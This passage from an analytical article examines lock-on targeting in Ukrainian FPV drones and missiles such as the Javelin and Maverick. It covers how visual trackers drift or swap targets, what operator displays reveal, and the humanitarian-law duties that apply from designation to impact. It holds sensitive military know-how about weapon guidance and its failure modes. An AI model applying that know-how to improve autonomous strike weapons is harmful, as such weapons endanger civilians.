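These accounts fit poorly with Ukraine's rule that a person must decide on every strike. Small Wars Journal summarises the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw the TFL-1, which the defence ministry has certified. Channel 24 describes the rule as covering only the final decision to strike. On that reading, a pilot who accepts a target box complies, even after giving it very little thought.

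Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment told reporters that his unit's drones lock on, follow targets and fly the last metres by themselves, but that the unit uses none that select and strike targets without an operator. Kokhanovskyy, who now works on systems to intercept Russian attack drones, says that the authorities and companies are discussing whether to relax the rules.

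## Whether the tracker stays on the object that was chosen

Major Polozhukho's pilots choose a target, and software flies the last metres. The pilot's choice determines what the drone hits only if the tracker is still following the same object at impact. People who consider the decision complete at lock-on assume it will be. Computer vision research explains how a tracker can drift off its object, and a few missile tests and accident investigations record cases where this apparently happened. Ukrainian developers build on open-source vision software, according to CSIS, so the published research is a fair guide to their trackers, though companies may have changed the details.

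### How a tracker finds the object again

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the security of camera drones, describes the usual tracking method in drones that follow a person. The software stores the marked part of the first frame as a reference picture, which engineers call the template. In each new frame it proposes several rectangles where the object might be, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, and the rectangle with the highest score becomes the target's new position. The drone then turns to center that rectangle in the picture and moves forward or back to keep it the same size. A weapon can use the same method to steer, but it lets the rectangle grow until impact.

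The patch with the highest score is only the best match among those compared, so if a truck has driven behind a barn, some other patch still scores highest. Engineers can set a minimum score below which the software reports the target as lost, but this has the same drawback as a detector's threshold. A high minimum makes the tracker drop the truck whenever dust blurs it, while a low one lets it keep tracking a poor match.

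The simplest tracker never changes its reference. According to *Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers* (2019), one well-known family of neural-network trackers originally worked this way. *Concurrent Tracking of Inliers and Outliers* (2014) notes that a fixed reference does not drift but cannot adapt when the target's appearance changes.

The target's appearance changes a great deal as an attack drone approaches. The dark smudge that the pilot marked becomes a truck with wheels, windows and a load. Software can enlarge the first picture to match, but it cannot add details that were never in it. A drone that approaches from the side and then dives also sees the truck's roof, which the pilot's picture may not have included. A tracker that kept only the first picture would match the new frames less and less well, and might eventually lose the truck or start following something else.

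### How quickly the marked picture fades

Most trackers therefore update the reference as they go. A common method is a running average:

new reference = (1 − r) × old reference + r × latest match

Here r is the share of the reference that each frame replaces. *Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers* gives 0.01, or 1 percent, as a typical value, and explains that engineers who fix r at one value assume that an object's appearance changes smoothly from one frame to the next.

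If each frame replaces 2 percent, 98 percent of what the person marked remains after one frame and about 96 percent after two. After 150 frames, which is five seconds at 30 frames a second, 0.98 to the power 150 remains, or about 5 percent. Half is gone after little more than one second. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for the 18 seconds of a drone's last 500 metres.

| Share replaced in each frame | Left after 1 second | Left after 5 seconds | Left after 18 seconds |
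|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 74% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 55% | 5% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 4% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| All | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A tracker that always replaces its reference with the newest view, as the Javelin's does, belongs in the bottom row. It matches each view against the previous one, so only that chain of matches connects it to the marked object.

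The fading matters because the first picture is the only one a person checked. *Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers* calls it "the only template which is without doubt on the object" and says that losing it is part of the reason a tracker cannot recover from drift.

A reference that retains only 5 percent of the original image can still be accurate. If every match was on the truck, the other 95 percent also shows the truck, more recently and more clearly. But if the matches have been sliding onto the road, only the original 5 percent is left to pull the tracker back.

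### Track drift

*A Diffusion Process on Riemannian Manifold for Visual Tracking* (2013) explains that updating the reference at every frame lets small errors accumulate until the reference no longer contains the target. If a tracker starts at the center of a truck 20 pixels wide, replaces its whole reference at every frame, and places each match a tenth of a pixel too far left, it will be 15 pixels off after 150 frames, which is past the truck's edge. Random errors to either side would mostly cancel and typically leave the tracker only about a pixel off, so serious drift usually requires errors in a consistent direction.

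The background can make the tracker drift off the chosen object. A rectangle drawn around a truck also includes some of the road, and the 2013 paper describes how background pixels that are steadier than the target can gradually shift the tracker's reference toward the background.

An obstacle can also make a tracker lose the chosen object. *Visual Tracking with Similarity Matching Ratio* (2012) tested a tracker that updated its reference at every frame and found no drift from small errors on a standard set of videos. The tracker failed when something covered the object very slowly, because each update added a few more pixels of the obstacle to the reference until they outnumbered the object's own. A quick interruption is easier to detect because the similarity score drops sharply from one frame to the next.

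One remedy is to keep the first picture and compare each new reference with it, which works as long as the object still looks something like it did at first. *Concurrent Tracking of Inliers and Outliers* updates the reference only when the target's size or brightness has changed noticeably and few of the tracked points look out of place. Before accepting a new reference, *BackTrack* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses it to follow the object backward through earlier frames, and rejects it if confidence in the result is too low. Lee and colleagues reported better results than earlier updating methods on several benchmarks, but their check only compares the new picture with what the tracker followed earlier, so it does not show whether the tracker was following the right object then.

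If a drone's tracker drifts from the chosen truck to the roadside, the drone will probably miss the truck by a few metres, which counts as a failed attack. If the tracker has drifted onto the wall of a house, the drone also hits something that nobody chose as a target.

### Track swap

A track swap can happen much faster than drift, because the tracker jumps to an object that looks much like the target. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) identifies nearby look-alikes, called distractors, as a substantial source of tracking failures. A distractor can also be part of the target itself, such as one wagon of a train when the tracker is following another. If the tracker jumps between parts of the target, the point of impact moves, but the weapon stays on the object the person chose.

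Suppose a pilot marks the third truck in a convoy, and dust hides it for a second. The fourth truck matches the reference almost as well and is driving in the same direction at the same speed, so the tracker switches to it and starts updating the reference from its image. If each frame replaces 2 percent of the reference, half of the reference comes from the fourth truck after little more than a second. The match score is then high again, and the software has no record of an error.

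How much a switch matters depends on what other vehicles are nearby. If the whole convoy is carrying ammunition, the pilot would probably have accepted either truck. If the target is alone on an open road, the tracker has nothing to switch to. The danger is greatest in mixed traffic, where the drone may hit a bus instead, and the pilot's reason for choosing the truck would not apply to the bus.

Designating a target from farther away gives the tracker more chances to switch to another object, as well as giving the pilot a worse view. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip two kilometres wide at a distance of one kilometre, but only 200 metres wide at 100 metres. Trackers usually search only near the target's last known position, which excludes most of the scene, but a truck ten pixels wide can still have several similar smudges close beside it.

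Current trackers handle look-alikes better than older ones. Many build on SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects in video that Meta released in 2024. These trackers keep several past frames in memory, whereas older ones blended everything into one reference. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* divides this memory into one part for how the target has looked recently and another for frames that help to tell it from a look-alike. *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025) describes another design that adds a model of how the target moves, which helps in crowded scenes but would not help much in the convoy, where all the trucks move alike.

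The strongest trackers still fail on things a person finds easy. *SAMITE* (2025) gives two examples from one of the best trackers available at the time. In a video of several coins, the tracker lost the middle one when a hand passed another coin in front of it. In another video, a horse left the picture and came back, and the tracker did not pick it up again. The paper uses these examples to present its own, better tracker, so they are not typical failures. Its additions made a modest difference, raising the main score on LaSOT, a standard set of long videos, from 72.1 to 74.9 out of 100.

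### Losing the target and finding another

Look-alikes cause the most trouble when the target leaves the view and returns, according to *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX*. While the target is in view, the tracker can compare it with its neighbours and has its approximate position from a thirtieth of a second earlier. After an absence, the tracker must rely on an old image and search an area that grows the longer the target is gone.

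Missile engineers have worked on re-acquisition for a long time. Hammon and Helton (1991), in *Imaging autotracker technology for guided missile systems*, listed the main subjects of the US Army's research on homing trackers, including finding faint targets again among clutter and following targets that were partly hidden or kept disappearing in "dirty battlefield conditions".

The best public measure of progress comes from tests on ordinary videos. *MOSEv2* (2025) introduced a deliberately hard benchmark, with small, camouflaged and frequently hidden objects, crowded scenes and bad weather. The software receives an exact outline of the object in the first frame and has to outline it in every later frame. The score, from 0 to 100, averages how much the drawn area overlaps the true area and how closely their edges match.

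MOSEv2 also scores two situations separately, because an average over the whole video can hide how well the software handles them. The software should draw nothing while the object is absent, and should find the object again when it returns. The score for the object's return excludes the part of the video before the object first disappears.

*VOS-Agent* (2026) reports results from a competition on this benchmark at a 2026 computer-vision conference. One entrant scored 69.82 overall, 79.12 when the object was absent, and 34.87 after it returned.

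A score of 34.87 could come from software that found the right object about 44 percent of the time, not 35 percent, if its outlines scored 80 whenever it had the right object and zero otherwise. The score also does not distinguish between drawing nothing and outlining the wrong object. In a weapon, drawing nothing means losing the target, while outlining the wrong object means striking something else.

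Trackers score much higher on easier videos. *The 1st Solution for MOSEv1 Challenge on LSVOS 2025* (2025) reports a best score of 0.8637 (about 86 out of 100) on a test drawn from the earlier version of the benchmark and a set of long videos. On the same measure, the 2026 entrant scored 70.99 on MOSEv2.

Neither figure transfers directly to a drone. The drone's task can be easier, because some MOSEv2 videos cut between camera shots, which never happens in a drone's feed, and a truck on an open road may stay visible for the whole attack. It can also be harder, because a pilot marks a point or draws a rough box rather than supplying an exact outline, and competition software can run on much larger computers than an FPV drone carries. The safest conclusion is that software that follows a visible object well can still be poor at finding it again after losing it.

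### A prototype that starts again after half a second

Designers have to decide what the software should do when the target vanishes. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Drexel University in which this choice is explicit. The prototype is a defensive drone that uses its own camera to find an incoming drone and moves sideways or up and down to block its path, like a goalkeeper.

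If the software receives no valid detection for 0.5 seconds, it clears the target and allows the tracker to start again. The defending drone also stops moving once its last detection is out of date. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in half a second and cannot always wait for a better image.

Yousuf and colleagues call a switch of targets in mid-flight "catastrophic" for such a system. They added a filter that rejects a detection implausibly far from the previous one, unless the detector is unusually confident in it. In a test of 1,827 frames, the software produced 30 false detections without the filter and none with it, though the filter also rejected one correct detection.

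The paper reports one flight of 104.5 seconds in detail. The software had a valid detection in 92.2 percent of its 3,326 updates, and there were two large jumps in the target's path. Detection got worse at close range, where the other drone's size in the image changed quickly and motion blurred the picture. A weapon meets the same conditions just before impact, although a truck is larger and slower than a small drone.

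The test conditions favoured a tracker that restarts, because there was apparently only one drone for it to find. The test took place indoors, in a space 20 metres wide and 40 metres long, with one target that a person flew by hand. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge the limits of an indoor test and published no overall rate of successful blocks.

No person chooses SCOUT's target, because its detector looks for any drone and picks the target from the start. If a lock-on weapon restarted in the same way, it might switch from the object a person had marked to one that software had found, which raises the legal question of whether the weapon has then selected a target. A pilot whose link still works can mark the truck again. If the link is lost, the software either resumes with the best match or flies on toward the last known position.

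### Seven Javelin shots in 2016

Tests on military ranges can show whether trackers fail in weapons the way they do in research. In 2016 the U.S. Army fired seven Javelin missiles of a new version, whose warhead was meant to work better against people and unarmoured targets. The Pentagon's operational test office reported that all seven locked on properly and launched. Five hit tanks and one hit a pickup truck. The seventh missed a three-man team in the open, of the kind that plants roadside bombs.

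The office blamed a combination of conditions on the test range for drawing the tracker away from the men while the missile was in the air. The failure happened after lock-on, in a mature missile, and the testers knew in advance what they were shooting at. The office did not explain what the conditions were, whether the tracker drifted or jumped, or where the missile landed.

Seven shots are too few to estimate a failure rate, because one miss in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than 50 percent. The Army had planned 21 flights but stopped because part of the new warhead kept failing to detonate.

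The missile missed people in the open, which the test office calls a secondary target for the Javelin. Its main purpose is to destroy tanks, but the same report notes that in recent wars soldiers had used it mainly against bunkers, caves, buildings, mortar positions, snipers and people planting bombs. A person is smaller than a tank, and the difference in temperature between a person and warm ground can be slight, so the tracker has less to lock on to. The tests against tanks are therefore weak evidence of how the missile performs against the targets soldiers had most often chosen.

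### The Maverick that hit a Marine vehicle

The best-documented combat case occurred on the night of 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War. A company of US Marines in light armoured vehicles was fighting Iraqi tanks near an outpost on the Saudi-Kuwaiti border, and American A-10 attack aircraft came to help. The A-10s carried an infrared-guided version of the Maverick missile, which, like the Javelin, locks on before launch.

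The U.S. Marine Corps' official history *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm* describes the minutes before the strike. The last A-10s to arrive reported that they could hardly see anything on the ground. The Marines twice fired tracer rounds at an Iraqi tank to mark it, but the lead pilot could not find it either time. He then dropped a flare as a reference point, and it landed a few metres behind one of the Marine vehicles. The ground controller told the pilots the tank was 1,000 metres north-east of the flare. The second A-10 fired, and its missile hit the Marine vehicle in front of the flare, killing seven of the eight men inside.

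Within days there were two explanations for the strike, and more followed. A chronology on GulfLINK, a Defense Department website about the war, gives the first official one under 3 February: the vehicle was misidentified while close to Iraqi vehicles of similar shape. On that account, a person chose the wrong target and the missile hit it as directed. Time magazine reported that the pilot had fired at an Iraqi tank, but that the hot exhaust of the Marine vehicle, which stood between the aircraft and the tank, had diverted the missile. That would be a track swap. By December, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), drawing on the Pentagon's final count of such incidents, reported that the missile had apparently lost its lock on an Iraqi target and gone astray.

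Families of six of the dead Marines sued the manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, claiming it had built the missile badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Families Sue Hughes Over Gulf War Deaths*, their lawyer relied largely on a Marine Corps report. The lawyer said an interview with the pilot showed that the missile had not performed properly and that the pilot had not mistakenly targeted the Marine vehicle. Hughes denied the allegations.

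The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, another official history, reports that an investigation placed the Marine vehicle about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target. This is hard to reconcile with the controller's figure of 1,000 metres, unless the pilot was aiming at a different tank. The tracker could have switched between vehicles even that far apart, because they can appear side by side in a seeker's picture if they lie along almost the same line of sight, which fits the account in *Time*.

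The position of the flare, however, suggests that the pilot may have locked the seeker on the wrong vehicle from the start. A pilot who had been told to look near a flare, and who could see little else, might well have picked out the hot vehicle beside it. The finding about the intended target does not rule this out, because a pilot can intend to hit one vehicle and lock the seeker on another without noticing. The later accounts agree, probably correctly, that the missile missed the pilot's intended target. It is still uncertain whether the seeker ever locked on to that target.

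### Why the court never settled it

A trial might have answered the question, since the government had recovered part of the missile and photographed its serial number. There was none because Letts (1993), the federal judge in California who heard *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*, ruled that federal law shielded contractors from such claims over weapons used in combat. He also accepted the government's claim that a trial would expose state secrets. The families would have had to prove that a defect had caused the strike, and Hughes might have replied that the pilot had erred or that the government had approved the design. Both sides would have needed information about the missile's abilities, the A-10's tactics and the pilots' orders, all of which the government refused to release.

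The ruling reached beyond this one missile, with Letts writing that "No aspect of a missile's design may ever be disclosed" in such a suit. It did make public one figure, the Secretary of the Air Force's statement that Mavericks hit their targets 90 percent of the time.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US forces fired 5,278 Mavericks in the war. If the 90 percent held for all of them, more than 500 missed. Only the one that killed American Marines led to a public discussion of its lock. A Maverick that jumped from one Iraqi tank to another would probably have been recorded as a hit, and one that followed a patch of desert as an ordinary miss.

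### Missiles that found another radar

The same magazine article describes a clearer case of a weapon resuming pursuit of the wrong object. The HARM is an American missile that homes in on signals from enemy air-defence radars. At least four of the more than 1,000 HARMs fired in the war apparently changed frequency on the way to Iraqi targets and picked up American radars. Two struck American positions, killing one Marine and wounding three. Two others exploded near American warships and hurt nobody.

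A HARM homes in on radar signals and has no camera. It could still confuse two radars, much as an image tracker can confuse two trucks, because many radars emitted the kind of signal it followed. The rate of four in 1,000 is low, but it counts only missiles that turned toward American radars, not those that homed in on an Iraqi radar other than the intended one, or on none.

Guidance errors caused a small part of the friendly fire in that war. The Pentagon counted more than two dozen incidents, and the magazine attributes most of the harm to people misidentifying targets. In the worst air attack, two A-10 pilots fired Mavericks at British armoured vehicles that they took for an Iraqi column, killing nine soldiers. The missiles apparently hit the vehicles the pilots had chosen. About an hour before the Maverick strike on the Marines, a TOW missile fired by one Marine unit hit another Marine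 vehicle in the same area and killed four men. A TOW has no tracker that could have jumped to another vehicle, so the gunner most likely aimed at the wrong one.

These cases support the view that choosing the target matters more than guiding the weapon to it. But they come from a desert war with few civilians nearby, where a missile that strayed from its target usually landed in sand.

### What is public about combat

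The public evidence from Ukraine is thinner still. The clearest example is the Lancet-3 that hit debris instead of an armoured vehicle. The footage looks like drift or a swap, but viewers cannot tell which from a video. Armies and manufacturers also choose which videos to publish. CSIS's success rates do not separate tracker errors from other failures. None of the manufacturers discussed here has published how often its tracker leaves the designated object.

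Secrecy aside, an army may not know whether the tracker stayed on the chosen object. If the pilot's video ends soon after lock-on, the pilot can learn what the drone hit only from another drone overhead or from someone who reaches the wreck. An observer who sees a burning truck may still not know which of two similar trucks the pilot had marked.

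## Whether the operator can tell what the seeker has locked on to

An operator has a better chance of checking the lock before a strike than anyone has afterwards, because the screen shows the target with marks that reflect what the software is doing. The U.S. Army's 2013 Javelin manual describes one such screen in detail, so the Javelin is a good test of how much those marks reveal.

### From flashing marks to solid ones

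A Javelin gunner can see four views through the same eyepiece. The launch unit supplies three: a daylight view, a wide thermal view and a narrower, more magnified thermal view. The fourth comes from the seeker in the missile's nose through an electrical connector, so the gunner loses it when the missile leaves the tube.

The seeker needs about ten seconds to cool after the gunner switches it on. Its picture then appears with four flashing corner marks, called track gates. While they flash, the seeker is working but has not locked on to anything. The gunner makes the gates larger or smaller until they frame the target, then squeezes and holds a trigger. Flashing crosshairs appear at the centre of the framed object. When the seeker locks on, the gates and crosshairs turn solid.

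A second trigger launches the missile, so the gunner can check what the seeker has locked on to before firing. If the lock fails, the gunner can see this and frame the target again, choose another or call off the shot. The missile's battery and coolant last about four minutes once the seeker is on, but the gunner usually has much less time to look. According to the manual, a vehicle that crosses a street or moves between buildings is in view for only 10 to 15 seconds.

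### What stays unknown after lock-on

The Army describes the launch unit's indicators as feedback on the gunner's own inputs. The solid marks show that the seeker has locked on in response to the gunner's command, but they do not identify the object. The manual covers locking on to tanks, bunkers and hovering helicopters, and the marks are the same for all of them.

Trainees also have to learn 20 status indicators around the edge of the picture, including those for battery charge, selected view, missile readiness and the self-test result. None of them concerns the target, and the display has no indicator for the quality of the lock, although the manual treats that quality as variable. The gunner judges it by eye, from how closely the gates fit the object.

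The marks also cannot show whether the tracker will stay on the object. A gunner who watches a lock hold for five seconds has tested the tracker only on a steady view from one direction, which it will not have in flight. All seven Javelins in the 2016 test had proper locks at launch, but one missed. According to the manual, gunners should consider the vehicle's speed and any cover it could reach before the missile arrives, but the display does not help them predict this. The flight takes about 14 seconds at 2,000 metres.

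The same limit applies to the Maverick that killed seven Marines in 1991. A mark showing only that the seeker had locked on would have looked the same whether the pilot had locked on to the Iraqi tank or the Marine vehicle.

### Two pictures of the same vehicle

The Javelin's display shows the gunner the seeker's own picture, which is its great strength. If a warm background hides a tank from the seeker, the gunner will also have trouble finding the tank in that picture, and so has a reason to hold fire.

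The seeker's picture is coarser than the launch unit's. The Army accepts this because the gunner "already knows what the target is" before switching to it. That reasoning holds only if the vehicle in the seeker's picture is the one the gunner identified a few seconds earlier. Lines in the narrow thermal view mark the area the seeker's picture will cover, so a gunner who keeps the vehicle between them should find it again after switching views.

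The gunner can easily tell what the seeker has locked on to when only one vehicle is in sight. If two similar vehicles are side by side, the gunner has to remember which was which while changing views and steadying a weapon of about 22 kilograms on one shoulder.

The seeker's view is one degree wide, which covers about 35 metres at a distance of 2,000 metres. If the original seeker's grid of 64 by 64 points spans that view, each point covers a little over half a metre. By this rough calculation, a tank 3.6 metres wide would be about seven points across when seen head-on, and a person about one. The gunner could see that something warm was there, and perhaps that it was the left-hand object of two, but could hardly tell whose tank it was.

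### A boat behind a wave

Some trackers can lose a target and pick it up again without any action by the operator. The 2020 manual for a commercial marine camera warns users about this, giving the example of a small boat that a large wave briefly hides. The software predicts the boat's next position from its earlier movement and tries to re-acquire it there.

The camera's marks resemble the Javelin's. While the software is trying to acquire a target, orange crosshairs flash twice a second inside a frame. If it has not succeeded after a set time, it stops trying and the user has to select the target again by hand. Once it succeeds, the frame disappears and a tracking icon comes on. The icon confirms that the camera is following something but doesn't show which object, so the user has to work that out unless they have turned on the optional box around the tracked object.

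Suppose a wave hides the fishing boat being tracked, and the software picks up a similar boat nearby. The tracking icon would look the same as before. The mistake does little harm, because a person watching the screen can look at the boat and cancel the tracking with a button.

Dust or smoke can interrupt a Javelin's tracker in flight in the same way as the wave, but the gunner no longer has a picture from the seeker. An FPV pilot with a working link could notice the interruption if the software showed it. But if the display keeps the same mark throughout, or the video freezes during the interruption, the pilot will see a locked target both before and after.

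### Locking on through a poor radio link

An FPV pilot's picture may also be worse than the drone's. In June 2026 Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, told the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal that designing such a drone starts with what the operator sees and what the drone sees. The onboard software gets its frames straight from the camera, while the pilot gets them by radio, which can blur, delay or interrupt them.

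Plaksin said that the more heavily jammers protect a target, the better the link has to be for the pilot to see it at all. He thinks the whole approach is at risk if the pilot cannot lock on properly or is not confident enough in the picture before the handoff. He has a product to sell, but here he admits that the automatic part of the attack depends on a good picture beforehand.

PG Robotics says the Lucky Shot attack drone can lock on from 1,000 metres, and from up to 1,500 in good weather. The company says field tests and combat have confirmed these figures. Even if the software can lock on from that far away, the pilot may not be able to tell what the object is. A camera with a 90-degree view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide would show an eight-metre truck, seen from the side at 1,000 metres, as about five pixels wide. A box around it with lines two pixels thick would take up more of the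 screen than the truck. A camera with a narrower view would show the truck larger, but would make it harder to find.

Delay adds to the difficulty. If the video reaches the pilot a fifth of a second late, a truck crossing the picture at 50 kilometres an hour has moved almost three metres by the time the pilot sees it. It moves farther while the pilot reacts and the command travels back. Software can correct for this, if designed to, by applying the mark to the frame the pilot was looking at. Otherwise the lock may land on the road behind the truck, or on the next vehicle.

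Pilots can wait for a better view before locking on, but jamming may cut the link first. This encourages them to lock on early, when the picture is worst.

Whether the operator can check the lock before attacking also depends on the order of the steps. As Plaksin describes it, the operator finds and assesses the target, decides to attack and confirms the lock before the software takes over. If the Lucky Shot works in that order, its pilots can check the lock before they commit to the attack, as a Javelin gunner can. In the Ukrainian video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted, the change from "Aim" to "Attacking" may mean that the lock and the attack began together. In that case, the pilot could check what the tracker was following only after the attack had started and while the video lasted.

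| Display | Mark | What it means | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin | Flashing track gates | The seeker is on but has no lock | Whether the object in the frame is the one identified earlier |
| Javelin | Solid gates and crosshairs | The seeker has locked on | Whether it has the right object and will stay on it |
| Marine camera | Tracking icon | The software is following something | Which boat, and whether it is still the same one |
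| FPV drone in the intercepted video | "Attacking" | The software has begun the attack | Which object it is attacking |

### What gunners have to prove

The Army's standard course for gunners lasts 80 hours and requires them to check that the gates and crosshairs are solid before launch. The final test has 11 exercises on an indoor simulator. A soldier must score at least 70 percent on each, with up to two more attempts at any exercise he fails. There is also an outdoor test, which includes locking on again after a lock breaks.

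The 70 percent is an overall score that combines the simulator's automatic grading with the instructor's observations, so it does not mean that a gunner may lock on to the wrong vehicle three times in ten. The manual sets no separate pass mark for locking on to the right vehicle. It also gives standards rather than results, so it is still unknown how often trained gunners lock on to the wrong one.

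The course has a separate test of telling vehicles apart. Trainees watch thermal videos and must correctly sort at least 10 of 11 vehicles as wheeled or tracked. They must then recognise at least nine of those they sorted correctly, which in the Army's terms means telling a tank from a troop carrier. A trainee can therefore pass with two mistakes. Telling friendly vehicles from enemy ones is a further skill. Under the manual, gunners practise it for half an hour a month.

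In training, another person can check the lock. The instructor's screen shows the same picture as the gunner's, and the manual tells coaches to watch where the gunner places the track gates, which it calls "a critical step". The instructor and gunner can replay the exercise together afterwards. Newer launch units also have a video port that can send the seeker's picture to another screen. The Army added the port for training, but it makes it technically possible for a second person to check the target at the moment of lock-on.

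*Javelin simulator delivers cost-saving, high-impact training* (Skelley, 2025), an article from the US Army centre that maintains the simulator, reports that more than 30 countries use it and that some of their soldiers may never fire a live missile until they need to. These soldiers learn lock-on from computer-generated scenes in which the software has a record of every vehicle's identity, and their first lock-on with a live missile may be in combat.

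### Trials of a sharper sight

Trials with soldiers might have supplied the missing error rate. In 2023 the Army compared a new, lighter launch unit with the existing one, in Alaska in March and in the Arizona desert in August. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported early results that year: soldiers with the new unit engaged targets at least as well as those with the old one, by day and night and in climates from arctic to hot desert.

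DOT&E confirmed that finding in its next annual report and judged the upgraded weapon effective. Soldiers preferred the sharper cameras, which the office considered better for identifying targets beyond the missile's range of 2,500 metres. Neither report gives the rate at which soldiers locked on to the right object. Further details are in a classified annex. The published comparison does not establish whether soldiers could tell what the seeker had locked on to, because they can do better at engaging targets for reasons unrelated to the lock display, such as finding the target sooner.

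The new unit also improves only one of the gunner's two pictures. The Army tested it with missiles already in stock, which have the old seeker. A missile with a new seeker is in development, but it was not ready for the 2023 trials, and the office expected development and testing to take another four years. Until that missile is ready, gunners will identify a vehicle in the sharper picture and then lock on using the seeker's picture, which is no better than before. They should misidentify fewer vehicles, but they will still have to match the vehicle across the two views.

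The trials found a software fault that caused three failures of the launch unit. DOT&E described this as a reliability problem unrelated to missiles following the wrong object. The programme corrected the software, but in its assessment for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E noted that soldiers had not yet tested the correction and recommended that they do so before the first unit received the equipment. The office expected urgent deliveries to begin between January and March 2026.

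### A display that would answer the question

Designers of augmented reality, which draws graphics over a view of the real world, face a related problem when several objects are close together and the software is unsure which one the user means. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) reviews earlier designs for marks that could show either which object is meant or how confident the system is. It leaves out abstract charts because the marks have to work on visible objects in the scene. A gunner who can see a vehicle for ten seconds also needs marks that work this way.

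A confidence score alone could mislead a weapon's operator, because it is high again soon after a track swap. The gap between the best match and the second-best would be more informative at the moment of lock-on. If the chosen truck scores 0.90 and a neighbouring truck 0.88, the software can barely distinguish them, whereas a swap is much less likely if the neighbour scores 0.40. A display like the Javelin's would show the same solid marks in both cases.

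A display could save the image in which the operator identified the target and show it beside the seeker's live picture, so the operator could check which object the seeker has acquired. It could also outline the whole patch of the image that the tracker is using. After an interruption, it could show that the software had lost the target and put the views from before and after side by side. The operator could then judge whether both showed the same object, which the software cannot do reliably.

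These additions have drawbacks. More marks hide more of a small target, and Yeh and colleagues found in a cueing experiment that marks draw attention away from whatever they do not point out. Comparing images takes seconds that the operator may not have. If the truck is only five pixels long in both images, the comparison is useless, and a better camera or a closer approach would help more than any redesign of the marks.

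Even a perfect display is useful only while the operator can both see the picture and act on it. A Javelin gunner's last chance to check the target is after the solid marks appear and before pulling the second trigger. After launch, the gunner can still watch the target and assess damage through the launch unit's narrow view, but cannot act on what it shows. An FPV pilot can check until the link fails, but cannot predict when that will happen, so a cautious pilot would treat lock-on as the last check and not rely on seeing the target afterward.

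## Whether a lawful decision at designation stays lawful until impact

An operator who treats lock-on as the last check has to judge whether a strike will be lawful seconds later. Before impact, a truck can drive into a village, a family can walk up to it, or its crew can climb out with their hands raised. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, imposes several duties when a person chooses a target and another that lasts until the weapon strikes.

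### What a person who marks a target must do

Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. The table lists the duties that matter most for lock-on. Its last column gives the matching rules in a 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Duty | Protocol I | Customary rule |
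|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | Articles 48 and 52(2) | 1 and 7 |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| In doubt, presume that a person, or an object normally in civilian use, is civilian | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | 6 and 10 |
| Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 |
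| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Spare people who are surrendering, or whom wounds have left defenceless | Article 41 | 47 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |

A tank is a military objective almost anywhere, but a hotel or a bus is one only while it makes an effective contribution to the fighting and its destruction would bring a definite advantage. A pilot who marks a bus because soldiers are riding in it therefore has to identify the bus and know how it is being used.

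Several of the duties extend only to what is "feasible". When Britain joined the treaty in 1998, it declared that the word means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. It also declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them from all sources at the time (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998). The operator's screen is only one of those sources. A pilot who sees a truck only five pixels wide has verified little by looking, but a reconnaissance drone may have followed it from an ammunition depot.

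Britain also holds that a person is presumed to be a civilian only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that this presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

Commanders and pilots share these duties. The treaty addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, and Anne Quintin argue in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (2014) that the duties fall on anyone who knows the risks and can in practice take precautions, not only on senior officers. When Volkov, the Khartiia commander, ordered a strike on a vehicle that a reconnaissance drone had found, he had to verify that it was a military objective. Whoever marked a vehicle through the second drone had to make sure that it was the same one.

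### Treaty and custom

By 2014, 173 states had joined Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine have both ratified it, so it governs their use of lock-on drones in the war between them. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran have not ratified it, but they are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as law.

The customary and treaty rules on precautions in attack are largely the same. Sassòli and Quintin found the rules in the ICRC's study substantially identical to those in the Protocol. They give weight to the military manuals of states that never joined it. The US Air Force, for example, published a pamphlet in 1976 that described the duty to cancel an attack in the same words the Protocol adopted a year later. The ICRC's study extends the same precautions to civil wars, which the Protocol does not cover. A group of experts who took a stricter view of what counts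 as custom agreed on nearly all of them.

Military manuals provide stronger evidence of customary law than states' conduct does. The Protocol also requires an attacker choosing among targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one least dangerous to civilians. Sassòli and Quintin concede that the history of warfare does not support this as a customary rule, and that the United States has reportedly denied that it is customary. They still count it as custom because so many states have accepted it since 1977.

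### A drone 36 seconds from its target

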